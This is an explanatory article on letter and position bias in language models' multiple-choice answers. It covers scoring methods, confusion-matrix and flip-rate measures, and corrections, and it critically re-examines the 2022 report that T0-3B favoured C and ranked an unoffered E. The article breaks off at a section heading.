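# Letter and position bias in language models' multiple-choice answers, and whether the answer counts of training datasets cause it

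## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

Language models that answer multiple-choice questions often pick some letters more frequently than those letters are correct. In *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation*, Strobelt, Webson and colleagues (2022) report that the model T0-3B, given options A to D, favoured C and also ranked E highly, although E was not an option. They suspected that this came from its training questions, some of which had three options and others as many as eight.

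To judge that suspicion, readers need to know how researchers get an answer out of a model, because only some methods can reveal an answer of E. They also need a rough idea of how training could give a model habits with letters.

### From probabilities to letters

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters, and a model's vocabulary is the full set it can handle. To produce a longer text, software picks one token (often the most probable), adds it to the end and runs the model again. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, explains this loop and the ways to get a test score from it.

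*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives an example from a school-science dataset. The question is what the Earth's core mostly consists of, and the options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz. The number of options, here four, is the question's answer count, and the letter of the correct option, here B, is its gold letter. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model assigns a probability to whatever might come next, including "B" and "C" but also "E", "The" and "Sure".

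A model can also be tested without lettered options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers score the text of each option ("basalt", "iron") separately as a continuation. The other options never enter the input, so a preference for a letter or a place in the list can't affect the score. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports a test of a model with 135 million parameters on two-option questions whose correct option always came first. With lettered options, the model scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when the order was reversed. In the cloze format it scored 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The lettered scores therefore almost entirely reflected a habit of choosing the first option.

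*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the researcher scores the full text of each option. Answers in this format can show position bias but not letter bias.

### Three ways to read off an answer

The most direct method is to let the model generate text and then look for a letter in the text. The independent tester Artificial Analysis does this for the two multiple-choice tests that its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still lists, one with four options and one with ten. Its main index no longer contains any multiple-choice tests. For many commercial models there is little alternative. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, used generated text for closed models, whose probabilities were unavailable, and probabilities for open ones.

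It can be hard to tell which letter a model chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 responses from eight small and medium-sized models, then compared their readings with those of automatic methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Simple pattern matching scored 97.9 when the prompt prescribed an answer format, but 84.3 when the models reasoned in writing first. A language model fine-tuned to extract answers scored 98.4 and 89.7. Some responses are ambiguous, such as "C. bank" when "bank" is option B, and researchers studying letter preferences have to decide whether to count that as C or B.

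Researchers can get a model's answer without having it write anything, by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the first token after "Answer:". They usually compare only the option letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025), for example, defines the prediction as the option letter with the highest next-token probability. Researchers could instead take the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, which is what the model would write first if the software always picked the top token.

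A "D" with a space before it and a "D" without one are usually different tokens, so an evaluator must choose which one to score. Across 15 models, the study found higher accuracy when it scored the token that includes the space. The difference reached 11%, and the choice changed which model ranked first.

The first token can also be a poor guide to the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the option the model chose in its text. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with the chat model Llama 2 7B and for 13.2% with the 70B version. Chat models often start with "Sure" or a refusal, in which case the option letters being compared were all unlikely first tokens.

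For a set of opinion questions, they added a dummy example to the prompt, with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C". Judged by first-token probabilities, Llama 2 70B then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt instead told it to give a letter first. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. A strong lean towards C can therefore come from a detail of the prompt, and first-token probabilities can make it look larger than it is in the model's written answers.

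**Rank classification.** Here the researcher fixes a list of allowed answers, computes how probable the model finds each one, and counts the top one as the model's choice. If an answer has several tokens, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₗ, its log-likelihood is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₗ.

Every extra token has a probability below one, so its logarithm lowers the sum, and raw sums therefore tend to favour short answers. A common remedy is to divide each sum by the answer's length l and compare the averages. Suppose "iron" is one token with probability 0.10, and "molten iron alloy" is three tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60. "Iron" has the higher sum of natural logarithms (−2.30 against −2.81), but the longer answer has the higher average (−0.94 against −2.30).

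*Multiple choice normalization*, a note from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, describes two other corrections. One divides an answer's log-likelihood by its number of bytes, which makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The other subtracts the log-likelihood the answer has without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit merely for being common.

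The developers of T0, the model family that includes T0-3B, used plain sums in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), while Strobelt and colleagues used averages. This difference could change which option text wins, but it should not affect letters, because each letter is normally a single token and its sum equals its average. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) lists this as one of the advantages of asking for letters. The narrow form of the first-token method is therefore rank classification with letters as the allowed answers.

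These choices change scores a great deal. Hugging Face reported that LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 on MMLU when it had to generate the letter, 0.636 when the scorer compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 0.488 when it compared the probabilities of each letter plus the option's full text. The choices also affect comparisons between versions of one model. When Abbas and colleagues stored a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision, its accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 9.8 points with averaged option-text scores, rose by 0.8 points with summed scores, and fell by 13.6 points with letters.

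### What a restricted list hides

Take a question with options A to D, and suppose that the model spreads its probability for the next token over five letters.

| Letter | Probability among all tokens | Share when only A to D compete |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.30 | excluded |

The model writes E if it is free to write its most probable token, but its answer is C if the researcher ranks only A to D. The four permitted letters have a combined probability of 0.70, so C's renormalised share is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. If C is the correct answer, the model earns a point under ranking and none under free generation. Qian and colleagues treat the raw probability of the correct answer (0.25) and its probability conditional on the set of options (0.36) as separate metrics.

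The renormalised column no longer includes E or shows how much probability lay outside the list. If A to D had held only 0.07 in total, in the same proportions, C's share would still be 0.36. Hugging Face gives an invented example in which a model scores a point for ranking the right letter first among four, although the token it would have written is "Zygote".

Discarding tokens outside the list of permitted answers is often reasonable. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate answers to opinion surveys, requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the valid option letters and renormalises their probabilities. This suits a survey because only the listed answers are valid. In a study of letter preferences, though, the discarded tokens are part of the evidence. Strobelt and colleagues could notice the E because their tool, PromptIDE,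 recorded the five most probable tokens from the whole vocabulary as well as its ranking of the permitted answers.

### Where habits with letters could come from

Developers first train a language model on a large body of general text. Many then use instruction tuning, in which they show the model tasks phrased as instructions, with the desired answers, and adjust it to make those answers more probable. The tasks usually come from many existing datasets. These datasets and the weight each one receives make up the training mixture.

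The weights matter because datasets differ greatly in size. T0's developers shuffled all their examples together, which amounts to sampling each dataset in proportion to its size. But they limited the weight of any dataset with more than 500,000 examples so that a few very large datasets wouldn't dominate the training data.

Small models may learn to answer with letters mostly during instruction tuning. The developers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) that models of about that size or smaller often struggle with the lettered format, so they generated new multiple-choice questions for instruction tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that after its models were trained on 122,000 examples, most of them from well-known multiple-choice datasets, their accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds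 rose from 0.23 to 0.66. A model that learns the format at this stage could plausibly also learn to favor some letters over others.

Whether it gets the chance depends on the prompt templates. A template is a pattern that turns a dataset entry into an input text and a target, the answer that the model should learn to produce. The question about the Earth's core can pass through quite different ones:

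- The input lists the options with letters, and the target is "B".
- The input lists the options with letters, and the target is "iron".
- The input lists the options without letters, and the target is "iron".

Only the first template trains the model to output a letter. The second puts letters in the input but does not require the model to produce one. This matters especially for a model like T0, which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the target. Instruction tuning trains T0 to produce only the target, so reading an E in a list of options does not by itself train it to write E. T0's developers drew their templates from a public collection that held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, almost twelve per dataset. The same dataset can therefore have letters as targets under one template and option texts under another, so a list of the datasets in a mixture is not enough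 to determine how many letters the model learned to write.

### Answer counts and gold letters

The number of answer options varies between datasets. Of the ten that Gu and colleagues standardised, BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande have two options per question, Social IQa has three, MMLU and four others have four, and CommonsenseQA has five. The number can also vary within a dataset, as in the two ARC science sets, where a few questions have three or five options instead of four.

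A question's answer count limits which letters can be correct, but it does not determine how often each of those letters is correct. For example, a three-option question labelled from A can never have D as its gold letter. The table counts the targets in two versions of a mixture of two datasets, one with 900 three-option questions and the other with 1,000 five-option questions. All the targets are letters.

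| Gold letters | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even in both datasets | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Even in the first; in the second, C correct 600 times and each other letter 100 times | 400 | 400 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

Both rows have the same answer counts. In the first row, these counts make D and E rarer than the other letters and leave A, B and C equally common. C becomes more common than A and B only in the second row, where the distribution of gold letters has changed. Gu and colleagues avoid the same kind of imbalance in the five solved examples they place before a test question by covering the letters evenly, rather than using a set with four As and one B.

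Changing the sampling weights does not make the counts for A, B and C differ either. If the developers of this mixture sampled the three-option dataset three times as often, with correct answers spread evenly across the letters in every dataset, A, B and C would each rise to 1,100 targets while D and E stayed at 200. Adding a two-option dataset with evenly spread correct answers would give A and B more targets than C.

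## What a confusion matrix reveals about letter preferences

Test questions have gold letters too, so you can check whether a model leans towards C by comparing how often it chose C with how often C was correct. The usual tool is a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each gold letter, how often the model chose each letter. Strobelt and colleagues used one to examine T0-3B. The invented matrix below shows a model's answers to 100 questions with options A to D, where each letter is correct 25 times.

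| Gold letter | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 0.84 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 40 | 19 | |

*Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026) explains how to read confusion matrices, which it applies to predictions of whether people travel by car, by bus or on foot. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The other numbers in row A count the questions with gold letter A that the model got wrong, and the other numbers in column A count the times it wrongly chose A.

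The diagonal adds up to 65, so accuracy is 65%. The model chose C 40 times, although C was correct only 25 times. C is also the most common wrong answer in every other row.

Accuracy doesn't show this lean toward C, because a model with 65 correct answers and 35 errors spread evenly over the letters would get the same score. The lean also helps the model on questions where C is correct, which offsets some of the errors it causes on other questions.

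The last column of the table shows the pattern better. Recall is the share of questions with a given gold letter that the model answers correctly. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, proposed the standard deviation of these recalls as a measure of selection bias:

√[ (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ],

where rᵢ is the recall for letter i, r̄ is the average recall and n is the number of letters. In the example the average is 0.65 and the four deviations are −0.05, −0.05, +0.19 and −0.09. Their squares average 0.0123, and the square root is 0.111, or about 11 percentage points.

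A letter's recall is also a rough estimate of the model's accuracy if every correct option were moved to that letter. The invented model should score about 84% with every correct option at C and 56% with every one at D. Zheng and colleagues tested models on MMLU with the correct options moved in this way. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all correct options at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B with the original order, but scored lower, at 65.3%, with all correct options at A.

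### Comparing choices with the gold letters

Forty C answers are too many only because C was correct 25 times. The same total would be unremarkable on a test where C was correct 40 times. Zheng and colleagues preferred recalls to raw counts because an uneven test can skew the counts of an unbiased model.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two open models of about 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English medical questions. The correct answer was A far more often than D.

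| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold letters | 33.7% | 26.1% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| Chosen by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.9% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 16.1% |
| Chosen by Jais-adapted-7B-chat | 13.0% | 21.6% | 49.0% | 16.4% |

Qwen chose A slightly less often than A was the gold (correct) letter, although it seems to favour A by about 7 points when compared with an even 25%. Its largest over-prediction relative to the gold letters was 3.9 points, for C. Jais over-predicted C by 27 points, which the distribution of gold letters cannot explain. Jais's accuracy was 36.9%, not far above the 33.7% it would get by always answering A.

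A model's measured preference for a letter can also depend on which tokens the researcher counts as that letter. On 4,927 Arabic questions, Jais often answered with an Arabic letter. When Mariya added the probability of each Arabic letter to that of its Latin counterpart, Jais chose C 59.6% of the time, although C was correct for 23.7% of the questions. With Latin letters alone, it chose C 28.5% of the time. Accuracy was similar under both methods (30.8% and 29.7%), so comparing accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

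Choi et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, introduced a measure that compares how often a model chooses each letter with how often that letter is the gold answer. The measure is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of questions with gold letter i and qᵢ is the share of answers that are i. It is zero when the two sets of shares match. For the invented matrix, it is 0.050 with natural logarithms.

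### How much of a pattern could be chance

Each recall in the matrix is computed from only 25 questions. For a proportion p measured on N questions, the usual standard error is √[p(1 − p)/N]. With p = 0.60 and N = 25, this is 0.098, or almost 10 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, but few tables of letter preferences include either.

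*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed with simulated tests that error bars built from this formula are too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. At a recall of 0 or 1, the formula fails because it gives an error of zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In the example, the 95% Wilson intervals for C's recall (65% to 94%) and D's recall (37% to 73%) overlap.

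Noise also inflates the recall deviation in small samples, because the deviation can't be negative. A model with no letter preference and a true recall of 65% for every letter would typically show a deviation of about 8 points on this test, so 11 points is weak evidence of a preference. A chi-square test of whether the four recalls are equal gives 5.4 on 3 degrees of freedom, a value that chance would exceed about one time in seven.

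Most of the evidence that the model prefers C is in its wrong answers, which is a good reason to publish the whole matrix and not only the recalls. The model made 31 errors on questions whose gold letter was A, B or D. If it had no preference among the wrong letters, about a third of these errors, or 10, would have landed on C, but 19 did. If C had been singled out before seeing the results, a count this high would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. Allowing for the possibility that any of the four letters could have been singled out afterward raises this to about 0.5%.

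Letter preferences are easier to distinguish from chance in larger samples. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 MMLU questions, 250 for each correct letter, which reduces the standard error of each recall to about 3 points. LLaMA-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. Both patterns are far too uneven to be due to chance.

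Long lists of options need even more questions to distinguish position bias from chance. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested whether a model's accuracy depended on the correct option's position among 12 or 24. In one of the 24-option tests, with 81 to 122 questions per position, accuracy differed by 21.4 points between the best and worst positions. That gap was only 0.7 points above the threshold the study had set for chance, and the gaps in the other five tests were below their thresholds.

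### A lean towards D in fifty answers

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, September 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. Its accuracy of 84% on 50 multiple-choice test questions looked unremarkable, but it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times.

An even spread would be 12.5 per letter. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

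(4.5² + 4.5² + 0.5² + 9.5²) / 12.5 = 131 / 12.5 ≈ 10.5.

With 3 degrees of freedom, a value this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Chauhan had also corrected an earlier stage of the system, which chose the papers to read, and the answer letters had stayed the same. The preference for certain letters therefore seemed to arise when the model answered.

D was also the last option, so the counts could not show whether the model preferred the letter or the end of the list. To counter both preferences, Chauhan kept the letters A to D in place, asked each question again with the option texts reversed and once more with them rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 92%, and the counts became A 8, B 9, C 13 and D 20. On a separate set of 41 development questions, the vote changed two answers, both from the over-chosen letter to the correct one.

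The evidence for a strong bias towards D is weaker than it first looks, because Chauhan could not see the test's gold letters and assumed that they were spread almost evenly. The corrected system made only 4 errors in 50 questions and still chose D 20 times, so D must have been correct at least 16 times. This is not unusual, since random placement gives 16 or more gold Ds in 50 about one time in six. The original system's excess of D answers was therefore at most 6, rather than the 9.5 implied by an even spread.

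The vote changed four test answers, all from wrong to right, but the number of Ds fell by only two, so at most three of the four can have moved away from D. Some of the gain may come just from asking three times, since the interface gave no control over the randomness in the model's answers. Chauhan calls six corrected answers "a weak basis for a mechanism claim", which seems right.

### Flip rate and positional skew

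A confusion matrix made from one order of the options shows which letters the model chose, but not whether it would have chosen the same options in a different order. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of both the recall deviation and Choi et al.'s measure in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*. An existing alternative, the fluctuation rate, is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes when the list is reversed, but it covers only two orders. Guda et al.'s own measure takes the variance of each option's probability over all possible orders and doesn't need gold letters.

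In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) found an exact link between the two kinds of measure. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options. A question with four options therefore has four versions, and each option appears once at each letter from A to D.

A model that always chooses "iron" for the question about the Earth's core answers A, B, C and D once each, so it adds nothing to any imbalance between letters. If a model instead answers A every time, it chooses four different options, and all four answers fall on one letter. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, did this when Ok and colleagues asked it which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A whether A was heat, electrical, solar or light.

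A question flips if the chosen option changes under any of the rotations. The flip rate F is the share of questions that flip. Let K be the number of options, and let gᵣ be the share of the flipped questions' answers that fall on letter r. The unflipped questions put exactly 1/K of their answers on each letter, so the share of all answers on letter r is

fᵣ = (1 − F) · (1/K) + F · gᵣ.

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

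fᵣ − 1/K = F · (gᵣ − 1/K).

Every letter's departure from an even share is F times the departure among the flipped questions. The standard deviations across letters therefore have the same ratio:

SD(f) = F · SD(g).

The left side is the pooled selection-rate deviation, which measures how unevenly all the answers fall on the letters. SD(g) is the positional skew.

Suppose a model flips on 30% of questions, and its answers to those questions fall on A to D in shares of 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. The skew is 0.061, and the pooled deviation is 0.3 × 0.061 = 0.018. A second model flips on only 10% of questions, but with shares of 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55. Its skew is three times as large, but its pooled deviation is also 0.018. The first model flips more often but leans only slightly towards D when it does, while the second usually picks D on the few questions where it flips.

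The recall deviation also splits in this way if the researcher uses all the rotations. It equals the flip rate times the spread, across gold letters, of accuracy on the flipped questions. Neither result holds for an arbitrary set of orders. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders per question, the product differed from the pooled deviation by about a sixth in a typical case and by two thirds in the worst. The 100-question matrix above can't be split because it comes from a single order.

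#### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open checkpoints (released versions of models) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They read each answer from the first-token probabilities of the option letters. After a cautious correction for multiple tests, nearly two fifths of the checkpoint–benchmark pairs showed a lean too large to be explained by chance.

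The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because every flipped question produces at least one wrong answer. A model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. But among four-option pairs with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect, the correlation was still −0.88. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. This is consistent with option order deciding the answer when a model is unsure, although the study did not test for a causal effect.

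Positional skew was much less closely related to accuracy (−0.33). It corresponded to the letter prior, the probability a model gives each letter before considering the content of the options. The researchers estimated this prior on 5% of each benchmark's questions and measured the skew on the rest. On four-option questions, the flipped answers were skewed in nearly the same direction as the prior, with a median cosine of 0.87 between the two patterns, where 1 would mean identical directions. The median cosine was −0.10 when the researchers assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters.

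Dividing the estimated prior out of the model's probabilities lowered the skew by about 36% and the flip rate by about 2%. Dividing out the scrambled prior raised the skew by about a third. So for these models, a preference among letters, or among the positions they mark, mainly affects which option unstable answers land on, and has much less effect on how many answers are unstable.

Testing four rotations misses some unstable answers. When the researchers ran all 24 possible orders on a subset of models and benchmarks, the average flip rate rose from 37.7% to 47.2%, though the ranking of the model-benchmark pairs stayed almost the same.

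Most of the 41 checkpoints date from 2024 or earlier. The study also includes three recent closed models from OpenAI, which answered 535 MMLU questions from five subjects, replying to each with a single letter. The last two columns show how often an answer changed when the researchers repeated a question unchanged and when they rotated its options.

| Model | Flip rate | Positional skew | Pooled deviation | Changed on repeat | Changed on rotation |
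|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 0.011 | 0.0038 | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 0.026 | 0.0030 | 6.2% | 6.7% |

None of the three models detectably favoured any letter. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers often, but they were spread almost evenly across the letters. It was also the only model for which rotating the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question unchanged. For the other two, most of the apparent sensitivity to order could be ordinary randomness, which is also a reason for caution about the PageRecall vote.

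#### Two corrections with different effects

The split also shows that methods with similar headline results can do different things. Ok and colleagues compared two kinds of correction on the open checkpoints, prior correction and the reversal product. Prior correction divides each letter's probability by an estimate of the letter prior. They estimated the prior in two ways, using PriDe, from Zheng and colleagues, and an adaptation of batch calibration. For the reversal product, they asked each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, multiplied each option's two probabilities and chose the option with the largest product.

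The table covers benchmarks with at least four options. Changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages. The placement range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when all correct options move to a single letter. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark changes between rotations.

| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Placement range | Rank reversals | Accuracy |
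|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 points | 10.5% | +2.9 points |

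PriDe and the reversal product both lowered the recall deviation from 6.4 to 3.6 points, so they look equal on that measure alone. However, PriDe did not change the flip rate. It mostly stopped unstable answers from concentrating on the favoured letter. The reversal product made many answers stable, and fewer model rankings then depended on the order of the options.

The reversal product removes only some letter preferences, because reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D cancels exactly, but a preference for the inner letters over the outer ones remains. By the same algebra, a preference for C alone would become a weaker preference shared by B and C.

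With the reversal product, the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every rotation also rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. On about two in five of the questions where a model's answer stopped changing with the order of the options, the model settled on a wrong option. In roughly nine of ten such cases, that option was already the model's most frequent choice across the different orders.

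## The 2022 finding: T0 favoured C and ranked an unoffered E

Strobelt and colleagues noticed T0-3B's odd results with answer letters while demonstrating PromptIDE, a tool they built to help people write prompts. They designed it for users such as a journalist who wants to find every citation of a precedent in court records but has too little labelled data to train a model. The user writes several versions of a prompt, checks each one on a few examples, refines the best and then tests it on a larger sample. The study appeared in a visualization research journal, and its passage about the letters is one paragraph long.

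### The test on RACE

The demonstration used RACE, a reading test that pairs each question with a passage and four options. The dataset has about 100,000 questions on 28,000 passages, all from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, according to *RACE*, a documentation page for the model-testing software EvalScope.

PromptIDE can score either the letters or the texts of the options. Strobelt and colleagues chose letters, reasoning that a simpler set of outputs can help the model. This choice also made a letter preference visible, because the tool draws its two summary displays only when the answers fall into the same groups across questions. In RACE, the four letters meet that condition, but the option texts don't because they change with every question.

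They first compared three ways to introduce the options: the line "Possible answers:", the line "Choose between A, B, C and D:", and no line at all. The line that named the letters did worst no matter how they introduced the passage, so they dropped it. They then tried adding an instruction at the start of the prompt. Most versions performed about equally well, but a few did worse, including "Please select the correct answer among all of the options." Finally, they picked one prompt and tested it on 100 questions.

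Strobelt and colleagues dropped the line that seems most likely to discourage an answer of E, since it tells the model which four letters to choose from. They report that including the line gave worse results, but not which letters the model preferred with it. E could therefore have appeared in T0's ranking partly because the prompt lacked this line.

### Where the E came from

After a test of this size, PromptIDE shows a confusion matrix and a list titled "Most Common Top 5 Predictions". The matrix uses rank classification, here with A to D as the allowed answers.

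For each question, the tool records the five most probable tokens, whether or not they are allowed answers. It then groups the questions by correct answer, counts how many times each token appeared within a group, and computes the token's average rank, from 1 to 5. It lists the most frequent tokens first and uses a green background to mark the token with the best average rank.

The list is meant to help users find better wording for their answers. In another demonstration, T0-3B sorted news articles by topic and often misclassified those labelled "Technology". For these articles, "Science" appeared in the list's top five even more often than "Technology" did. Strobelt and colleagues therefore changed the label to "Science" and got much better results when they ran the test again.

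For RACE, they write that the model often predicted E, and that C was "always the second most frequent prediction when it is not the correct label". They cite the two displays together without specifying which observation came from which. E can't appear in a ranking of only A to D, so the evidence for E most likely came from the list. This is an inference from how the tool works, but the list's title is consistent with it, because under that title every token in the top five counts as a "prediction".

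### The fifth place

If T0-3B has learned to answer questions like these with a letter, then A, B, C and D will usually take four of the top five places. E is a natural candidate for the other place, because it is the next letter of the alphabet and the usual label for a fifth option. Even if E came fifth on every question with a probability of only 0.001, far below the other four letters, the list would show it as often as A, B, C or D.

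The average rank helps distinguish such cases, but it isn't enough. The invented cases below all concern 25 questions with the same gold letter.

| Where E ranked | Appearances in the top five | Average rank | Times E came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth every time | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Third 15 times, fourth 10 times | 25 | 3.4 | 0 |
| First 10 times, fifth 15 times | 25 | 3.4 | 10 |
| First every time | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |

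The number of appearances is the same in every row. An average rank of 3.4 is compatible with ten first places or with none. More generally, a token that appears n times with an average rank of r can have come first at most

n(5 − r) / 4

times, which happens when all its other appearances are in fifth place. Only an average below 2 guarantees that the token came first at least once.

In their discussion, Strobelt and colleagues give neither E's average rank nor the number of times it came first. One early user complained about a label in the interface, "frequency > 5 | avrg rank < 5", which looks like a rule for what gets into the list. If a token has to meet both conditions, E's place in the list shows only that it appeared at least six times and ranked above fifth at least once.

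E's rank still matters, though, because the four offered answers don't necessarily take only four places in the list. The list counts tokens, and one answer can correspond to several. In a test where T0-3B judged whether one sentence follows from another, "Yes" and "yes" were separate entries, as were "No" and "no". When the correct answer was yes, "No" tended to outrank "Yes", but "yes" tended to outrank "no". On RACE, lower-case letters and the opening words of the options could also have ranked above E. If E regularly outranked them, T0-3B did favour it somewhat.

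Strobelt and colleagues report no test of how often T0-3B would have answered E if E had been allowed, so this remains unknown. PromptIDE lets users choose the allowed answers, so the researchers could easily have added E and counted the questions on which it ranked above the four offered letters. They could also have let the model write its answers and counted the letters.

### How strong the lean towards C is

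C was an allowed answer, so the matrix could record it. The claim most naturally means that when A, B or D was correct, the model chose the correct letter most often and C second most often. Because this comparison looks at each correct letter separately, an excess of questions with C as the correct answer could not have produced the pattern.

However, Strobelt and colleagues describe only the order of the letters, and C could have come second by a small margin. Suppose A was correct for 25 of the questions and the model got 15 of them right. If it chose C for four of the other ten and B and D for three each, C would come second by one answer.

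The order alone is also fairly likely to arise by chance. If a model has no preference among the wrong letters, C has a one-in-three chance of attracting the most errors for any one of the other gold letters, leaving ties aside. The chance that it does so for all three is

(1/3)³ = 1/27,

or about 4%. But A, B or D could have stood out in the same way, and people would probably have noticed that as well. The chance that some letter does so is 4/27, or about one in seven.

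The invented matrix in the previous section has the same pattern, and C's lead there was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. T0-3B's counts might be just as lopsided, but the order alone doesn't show whether they are.

The evidence would be even weaker if the claim about C came from the top-five list, which also groups questions by correct answer. All four offered letters probably reached the top five on nearly every question, so their totals would be almost equal. C could then rank second only because another letter missed the top five on one or two questions.

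Even if T0 reliably favoured C, that wouldn't show whether it favoured the letter or the third position. Strobelt and colleagues don't report any test with the options in a different order, so C was always the third option. They also tested only one model with one prompt, and a lean towards C can depend heavily on the prompt, as it did for Llama 2 70B.

### The suggested cause

Strobelt and colleagues write that their observation "hints at potential class imbalances in the training mixture" and "warrants more investigation". A class imbalance means that some answers occur more often than others in the training data. They then found that the mixture's multiple-choice datasets range from three options (CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions) to eight (QASC, a set of science questions). They write that this range "leads to the high frequency of labels A, B, and C".

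The last statement is much firmer than the "hints" before it, but they publish no count of letters in the training data to support it. It also doesn't quite match their results. A high frequency of A, B and C might explain why a model neglects the later letters, but T0-3B stood out only for C among those three, and also for E, a later letter.

Still, the suggestion came from people who knew the data well. Two of the tool's authors, Victor Sanh and Albert Webson, had helped lead the development of T0. The list of contributions in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* credits Webson with reviewing and selecting all its training and evaluation datasets, and Sanh with managing the collection of prompts.

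A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on mixtures that differ only in their answer counts, and compare the letters they choose. Strobelt and colleagues did not retrain any models, but a rougher comparison was possible with existing ones. BigScience, the research collaboration behind T0, had released larger versions with 11 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures. According to *T0pp*, BigScience's documentation page for these models, T0+ had the same training datasets as T0 plus several more, including RACE and other multiple-choice sets. If the mixture shapes letter preferences, these two models might well favour different letters. A difference would not prove that answer counts were responsible, because the added datasets also differ from the others in subject, wording and gold letters.

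T0-3B was instruction-tuned on the same mixture of datasets as the original T0, which did not include RACE, so this tuning cannot have taught it which letters tend to be correct in RACE. If its preference for C is real, it came either from other training data or from the prompt and the order of the options.

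## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a position

The test of T0-3B did not show whether the model favoured the letter C or the third place. Letter bias, also called token bias, is a preference for the label itself, while position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as third or last. To tell the two apart, researchers need tests in which the same letter doesn't always mark the same place.

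### What each change to the prompt predicts

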